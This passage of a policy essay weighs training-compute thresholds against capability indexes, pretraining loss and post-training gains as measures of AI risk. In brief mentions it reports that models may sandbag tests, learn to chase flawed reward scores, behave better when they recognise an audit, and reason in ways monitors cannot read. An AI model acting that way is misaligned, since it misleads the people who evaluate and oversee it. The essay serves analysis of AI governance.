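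| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Expert risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | High |

Parameter count and the amount of data add little information beyond training compute, which already reflects both. Parameter count is also misleading by itself. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, can have far more parameters than another model without being more capable. A developer can also prune parameters with little loss of performance. A token count doesn't reflect the quality of the text, which has no standard measure.

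Capability tests are the strongest alternative to compute. They measure something closer to harm, and Heim and Koessler rate them above compute for tracking risk. But a model that fails a test may still have the skill, since a small change in the wording of a question can change the result. A company can also pick easy tests, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' published capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them or verify whether a model has crossed one.

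Heim and Koessler prefer compute because they want an initial filter that works before there is a model to test. This is a strong argument for pretraining runs, but most experiments start from an existing model that the company may already have tested. Before an agent test, a reviewer can look up the agent's capabilities, which are a better guide to the danger than the test's FLOP count. Capability scores are less useful before a fine-tuning run because they don't show what the new training will add. Even so, a company could use the starting model's capabilities to decide which experiments on existing models to review, and use compute for new pretraining runs.

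The number of users is a good indicator of how many people a faulty model could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks to society. The number of users is a poor indicator of the danger from theft of a model or from a model that pursues its own aims, and an experiment on an unreleased model has no users.

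Experts can estimate the risk of harm directly by listing the ways a model could do damage and judging how likely and severe each would be. There is little historical data to check these judgments against, and an expert can miss an important scenario. The estimates also take a lot of work, so they are more practical for a few hundred experiments than for ten thousand. Heim and Koessler would use the estimates to inform decisions about safeguards, but not to determine those decisions.

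Rules based on a developer's size mainly protect small companies. California's SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just under the compute threshold or restructure to avoid the revenue one. As prices fall, it takes more compute to reach a fixed spending threshold. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would have covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, according to the blogger thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the spending condition would have been the stricter one. Two years later, $100 million would have bought nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Within a single company, revenue can't be used to choose which experiments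 to review, because every experiment has the same developer.

### Hooker's objections

Hooker argues that, at least for thresholds as governments have written them, FLOP is not a meaningful measure of risk and a fixed threshold is not a good response to that risk.

Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing quickly. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to about 77 percent within two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. She attributes much of the progress to better data and better training methods, including distillation and training on human feedback. Tools, longer inputs and the ability to look up documents improve a model further while adding little or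 no training compute. New architectures can change the relationship altogether, as the transformer did for language.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute than they look, because they rank models by parameters. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 0.67 trillion. Some of the small models' advantage may therefore come from training on more tokens. The rest of the argument still holds, since Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher with about the same compute.

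Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, while policymakers need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond the data. She accepts that some skills are more predictable, such as writing code, where performance has followed a fairly regular trend over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

Even a perfect forecast of capability would leave out much of the risk. Two models can have the same FLOP count even if only one has had safety training. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their private training data, but Hooker notes that these problems appear in models far below the legal thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based partly on her essay, adds that risk depends on the contents of the training data and the setting in which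 people use the model. It compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, without considering whether the current is powering a refrigerator or flowing through a dangling live wire.

Cohere expects companies to respond by limiting compute and improving their models in other ways. Regulators would then watch large, harmless models and miss capable small ones, while safety teams would have less time for existing problems such as bias and misinformation. Cohere develops language models itself, so it has a stake in how governments regulate them. Its prediction about how companies would respond is still plausible, because there are many ways to improve a model without much more training compute.

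It is hard to dispute Hooker's complaint that none of the policies she examined explained why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. She contrasts these thresholds with the fixed weight doctors use to decide which newborns need extra care. Birth weights follow a stable, bell-shaped distribution, whereas training compute is heavily skewed towards a few very large runs and its distribution shifts from year to year.

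Hooker worried that the 10^26 threshold would have no practical effect, because no released model had reached it when she wrote. The problem now is the growing number of models above it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Grok 3 crossed the threshold in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center also finds no strong technical basis for the number 10^26.

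Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, under which regulators look at the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures that includes tests for the specific risks governments care about. This would give regulators a predictable amount of work. But developers could not know before training whether a model would rank high enough for review, because that depends on everyone else's models. Regulators would also review the same share of models whether all of them were dangerous or none were. In a company that runs 10,000 experiments a year, reviewing the top 5 percent means 500 reviews. If AI agents added 40,000 tiny experiments, it would mean 2,500, and the extra reviews would go to smaller and smaller runs. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, which developers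 could check before training.

### A filter and its purpose

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds. They argue that the thresholds are an initial filter, which should trigger only cheap and reversible requirements, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level before they carry out a full risk assessment.

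Transformer's article applies the same idea to dangers that may appear in the next generation of models, such as serious help with building biological weapons. Regulators could set the threshold just above the compute used to train current models, test every model that crosses it, and raise the threshold if the tests find no such dangers. The article argues that testing every new model instead would require thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, at a cost many startups couldn't afford.

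This reply mostly answers the complaint about needless reviews, since a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to pass some tests. It doesn't answer the complaint about misses. In the earlier illustration, the high threshold missed 20 risky experiments, and even perfect tests would not find them because only experiments above the threshold are tested. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute filter might miss some dangerous models. They rely on other rules to cover those models, and say that most AI regulation should not depend on compute. A company that exempts small experiments from review would likewise need some protections that apply at every scale, such as limits on the passwords and networks an agent can access.

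Hooker wants governments to state which risks they have in mind, invite technical reports from a variety of experts, and base any fixed threshold on scientific consensus. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts rated 98 statements, and members of the public could submit their own views. Participants generally agreed on having several types of threshold, each with a specific purpose, but were divided on the role of training compute.

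Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. As algorithms improve, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability has to fall, while one meant to spare small developers has to rise, because more of them can train models at the current threshold. Inside a company, a rule meant to protect valuable models from theft could sensibly use cumulative training compute, which roughly indicates what a thief would gain. A rule meant to stop agents from misusing their access would have to be based on the access itself.

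## What records of released models show

The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, and the models they produce have become steadily more capable, so compute and capability rise together across several years of released models. A compute threshold, however, sorts models or experiments that exist at the same time, so it works only if those with more compute are usually more capable. The trend doesn't establish this, because training methods also improved over the same years and it cannot show how much of the gain came from them.

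### A common scale for capability

Models released years apart rarely took the same tests. The strongest models now get nearly full marks on old benchmarks, and researchers never ran many of the old models on the new ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same method to mathematics benchmarks, with this formula:

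P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a model with ability 2 units higher answers correctly 88 percent of the time. Because models and questions share a scale, the method can compare models tested on different questions. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

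Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index mixes internal benchmarks with public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. The two versions differ a little, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 147 on Epoch AI's and 149 on Anthropic's. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. Both indexes measure performance on tests rather than harm.

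In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the scores of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures but not on the fourth, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of task, which may explain the difference, but the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

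The report could not isolate a cause because, within a few months, developers had increased reinforcement learning, spent more compute on each answer and started training models to reason in writing. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

### Trends over time and comparisons at one date

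Suppose a reviewer tried to learn the value of compute from these trends. The largest runs grow fourfold a year and the best score rises 14 points a year. A fourfold increase is 0.6 of a tenfold one, so the reviewer would conclude that ten times the compute is worth about 23 points, more than the whole distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But this credits compute with every improvement that arrived in the same years. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, the reviewer can take algorithmic progress out:

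| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Points from ten times the compute at one date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 23 |
| 3× | 12× | 13 |
| 60× | 240× | 6 |

On these assumptions, a run with ten times the compute of another run in the same month would beat it by 6 to 13 points, between a quarter and a little over half of the gain expected from the trend. That is still a real advantage, but a year of progress in methods could cancel it.

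Training compute predicts benchmark accuracy best when the training recipe stays fixed. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) held the ratio of tokens to parameters constant and found that a simple power law in the training budget described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This is more encouraging than the finding by Lourie and colleagues that performance on most tasks does not improve smoothly as loss falls. But released models come from companies whose recipes differ and change at different times.

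In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist writes that the scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, between the two speedups, the same amount of training compute would have produced different amounts of capability at the two companies.

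Forecasters can predict a model's capabilities without using compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting AI agents' scores, with inputs that included release date and compute. Over several years the two are correlated, because newer models usually take more compute. Separating their effects would require the FLOP totals of many models, which AI companies usually keep secret, so outsiders have had to rely on estimates.

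### How quickly smaller runs catch up

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress, up to 60-fold a year, refer to the drop in compute needed to match a score that some model has already reached. At that rate, a new run would need only a tenth of the compute to match a run from about seven months earlier.

These figures combine better pretraining, which reaches the same loss with fewer FLOP, and better post-training, which achieves a higher score at the same loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov isolated the part that pretraining loss does not capture. He measured the pretraining loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A linear fit using that loss and the release date explained 90 percent of the variation in the reasoning models' capability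 scores.

Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. Scores of the best open models overall rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress (margin of error 35 to 75 percent) came without any reduction in loss. At that rate, a developer who kept reusing the same pretrained model would gain a year of frontier progress in just under two years. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to the leading closed models. The method is still right for this question because it estimates the effects of date and loss separately. A similar regression with FLOP in place of loss would be the most direct test of a compute threshold.

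Anthropic's recent releases suggest that smaller closed models can catch up with larger ones within months. Opus 5.5 has a smaller base model than Fable 5.2. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on Anthropic's index, above the 169.9 of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has not published the size of either model, so the comparison depends on Fable 5 being about as large as Fable 5.2.

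### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who led the 2020 research on scaling laws with Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The models below 10^26 FLOP included some that pushed the frontier of capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He added that as AI takes over more algorithm research, progress could speed up even if training runs barely grow.

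The figure includes post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed this in a follow-up message. This rules out the simplest way to explain the statement away, which is that Anthropic counted only pretraining and left out a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

McCandlish's statement gave no total for any model and did not name the models below the threshold. It also did not explain how Anthropic counts training compute, including whether it includes compute used for synthetic data or abandoned runs, or how it treats low-precision operations. In the earlier example, those choices changed one model's total by 60 percent, enough to move a model from 7 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^26.

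"Most" also allows for the largest models to be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who publishes estimates of model sizes, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, using more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks the models below 10^26 FLOP probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in an 8-bit number format. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic used about 25,000 H100 chips rather than 50,000, and a 16-bit format, in which the same chips perform fewer operations. Nesov is an outsider who followed the field closely, but the earlier estimate was probably too high by a factor of three or more.

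If Nesov is right about the largest models, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still catch the strongest Claude models. It would miss some that advanced the frontier when they came out, and more as methods improved. Nesov estimates that the pretraining improvements of 2026 amount to about a 3-fold gain in effective compute. On that estimate, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with the new methods could train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan expects further gains, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit its own pace.

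Outsiders can't check McCandlish's statement, but it does not obviously serve Anthropic's interests. McCandlish concedes that the disclosure helps competitors. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If it does, a November news report that put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP could be right about other companies' models and wrong about most of Anthropic's.

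Anthropic uses a lot of compute overall, even though its individual runs are modest. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost 0.7 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it. A company's total compute may therefore be a good guide to how fast its models will improve, even though the FLOP of one run is a poor guide to how strong that model will be.

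### What the loss curves add

OpenAI and Anthropic have published no compute totals for their recent models, but in late 2026 both published something close to the next step between compute and risk. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki calls the measure perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence, by training it to compress or predict a huge amount of data, and that other methods mostly put this intelligence to use.

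GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These numbers are lower than the losses of around 1.9 in the earlier worked example because OpenAI used different text, so the two sets can't be compared.

Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analyzed the 13 published losses. OpenAI had measured all of them on the same held-out data from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier pace, loss would have taken six and a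 half years to fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

Pretraining at OpenAI had barely improved for a long time before that. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but had similar losses, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the sudden change came after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research to chips it already had. If so, the curve shows a one-time catch-up in which more compute and better algorithms both played a part, and loss alone does not show how much each contributed.

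Measurement problems could also partly explain the shape of the curve. Toby Ord raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test data are limited. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that. Ord also objected that newer models train more on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov's results weaken this objection because they barely changed when the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

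Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve, which starts at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The table gives both companies' losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, as 机器之心 reports them. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with their public ones, which slightly favors Claude.

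| Model | Company | Pretraining loss (company's own units) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
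| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | Anthropic | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across the five OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and score is −0.88, so a lower loss goes with a higher score. Almost all of that correlation comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, the only model from 2026. Among the other four, which OpenAI released within a year of one another, the correlation is +0.08, which is close to zero. With nearly the same loss as GPT-4o, o3 scored 22 points higher, a gain that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored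 12 points less. It was an unusually large model, so a FLOP count would probably also have suggested a higher score than it got.

The three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rise by 10.5 points. Loss tracks score much more closely across Anthropic's seven models from June to November 2026, with a correlation of −0.95, although the August internal model had both a lower loss and a slightly lower score than Opus 5.5. The samples are tiny, and time accounts for part of the correlation, since the newest model in the group is also the strongest. The results fit the explanation that loss ranks a company's models well while its post-training stays much the same and badly while post-training is changing fast.

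### Loss as a replacement for compute

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732. If log-perplexity kept falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

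Loss has a clear advantage over FLOP because it reflects algorithmic progress without anyone having to estimate effective compute. Kaplan agrees that it tracks capability far better than total training compute does, and values it as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be. Loss also takes longer to reach a ceiling than benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss much better than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency seem to account for much of the recent speed-up in AI research.

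The paired figures show, though, that loss does not measure what post-training adds. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. If Ivanov's result for open models holds for closed ones, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

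Comparing losses between companies is harder than comparing FLOP, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one company's tokenizer splits the text into 1,300 tokens and another's into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.61. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy, and it is, since one can divide by characters instead. The choice of text is a bigger problem, because each company now uses its own private data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

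Companies could also stay within a limit on loss by making their loss look worse than it is. Kaplan lists several ways to do this with little effect on the finished model, including changing how parameter updates shrink near the end of training, adding other training goals and testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could worsen it and give up almost nothing, but to lower its capability score it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Catching such tricks would take skilled auditors with access to the training code and data.

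A cap on loss would also let companies keep finding better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress could leak to others, or let a company that broke the agreement catch up very quickly. They still support a cap if a reasonable third party enforces it, because they expect even an incomplete limit to gain time and be easy to improve.

Loss has drawbacks that matter more to a reviewer choosing among experiments than in a debate between whole companies. A company can't measure the loss of a pretraining run before it starts. It could forecast the loss from smaller runs with its own scaling law, but the planned FLOP would be one of the inputs, so the result would be a compute threshold with a valuable correction for the company's current methods. Pretraining loss also doesn't help a reviewer compare fine-tuning runs or agent tests on the same pretrained model, because they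 would all get the same number.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also worries that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the intended task.

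Anthropic compared four models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each one for misaligned behavior, with lower scores better. The scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is a rare comparison of risk among models of the same date, and its result runs against the assumption behind compute thresholds that risk rises with compute. The audit measured only the tendency to misbehave, and a larger model that misbehaves less often could still do more damage when it does.

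Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better because it was being audited. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human and automated monitors less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this risk, and also that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. But Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve with pretraining as well.

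## Tests of post-training and inference compute

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on the capability index, although the two had nearly the same pretraining loss. Most of that gain must have come after pretraining, and a compute threshold accounts for such a gain well only if the gain also took a lot of compute. Researchers have estimated how much compute such gains take by comparing models with improved versions of themselves, and by using what developers publish about each stage of training.

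### Gains that need almost no training

Developers can improve a pretrained model in several ways that take little compute compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning on selected examples can teach it a new task or how to use a tool such as a search engine. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can improve its answers without changing its weights. Scaffolding is software around the model that divides a job into parts, passes results between copies of the model and lets it retry after a mistake. A developer can also have the model write many answers to one question and pick the best.

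*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures the gains from post-training enhancements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The paper compares the test scores of a model trained efficiently with C FLOP, with and without an enhancement. It then estimates C′, the training compute a model of the same family would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

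Fine-tuning Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools took about 0.1 percent of its pretraining compute. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. The table gives this and five other examples from Davidson and colleagues.

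| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding that runs the model as an agent | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80× |
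| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the pretraining compute.

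These 2023 figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and most of their estimates are lower bounds because they come from an enhanced model beating a larger one. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but not with translation, whereas extra pretraining tends to help with almost everything. Narrow gains can still matter for safety if the subject is dangerous, such as controlling laboratory robots that synthesize chemicals. Because many people can afford to add enhancements, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, under which developers put protections in place before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

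### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company further trained its own pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program rewarded those with a correct result in the required format. The training included no examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this first version, R1-Zero, improved during training from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest. Its answers also grew much longer. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and both the length and the score jumped.

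DeepSeek reports that the reinforcement learning and the preparation of fine-tuning data took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. The company published this figure only when it revised the paper, months after the model's release, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2,788,000 chip-hours, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Epoch AI calculates in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that pretraining used about 2.66 million of those. The reinforcement learning and data preparation added about 5 percent to DeepSeek-V3's total.

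The 147,000 chip-hours added even less to the FLOP. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI assume that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, because so much of the work is inference. At those speeds, the chips performed between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1 to 3 percent of the 3.3 × 10^24 used in pretraining (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). Before DeepSeek disclosed its costs, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had estimated about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the reinforcement learning, or 20 percent of the pretraining FLOP. That estimate was probably at least six times too high, so outsiders' figures for other companies' post-training deserve similar caution.

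This training barely changed the model's cumulative compute, but the model's score on a hard test rose fivefold. DeepSeek warns that better reasoning lets the model give more workable plans to someone who tricks it into helping with, for example, making explosives. DeepSeek rates the model's overall safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

OpenAI has published less about o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, its likely starting point. With this training and longer thinking, the score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The article argues that spending the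 same compute on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. The corrected 2022 scaling law also predicts little gain, since 10 percent more compute at 10^25 FLOP lowers the predicted loss by less than 0.002.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then uses the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across three benchmarks and two companies' models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a plausible range from 1 to 100.

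A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that reasoning training and longer thinking at the time of use contributed about equally to the improvement. The comparison assumes that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. They gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken, for example, perhaps because such tasks are harder to train for than mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

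### How the two stages now divide the compute

Reasoning training used so little compute at first that companies could expand it very quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's and released o3 four months later. Epoch AI put the growth of reasoning-training compute at tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. One more tenfold increase, from just under 10 percent of pretraining compute, would make the two stages about equal. After that, reasoning training can grow only as fast as total training compute.

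As post-training methods changed, OpenAI's models with more training compute were no longer always more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with round numbers. If a model reached a certain performance with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training, newer post-training methods could reach it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it on many useful tasks, such as coding. These are outside estimates, but they are consistent with the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3.

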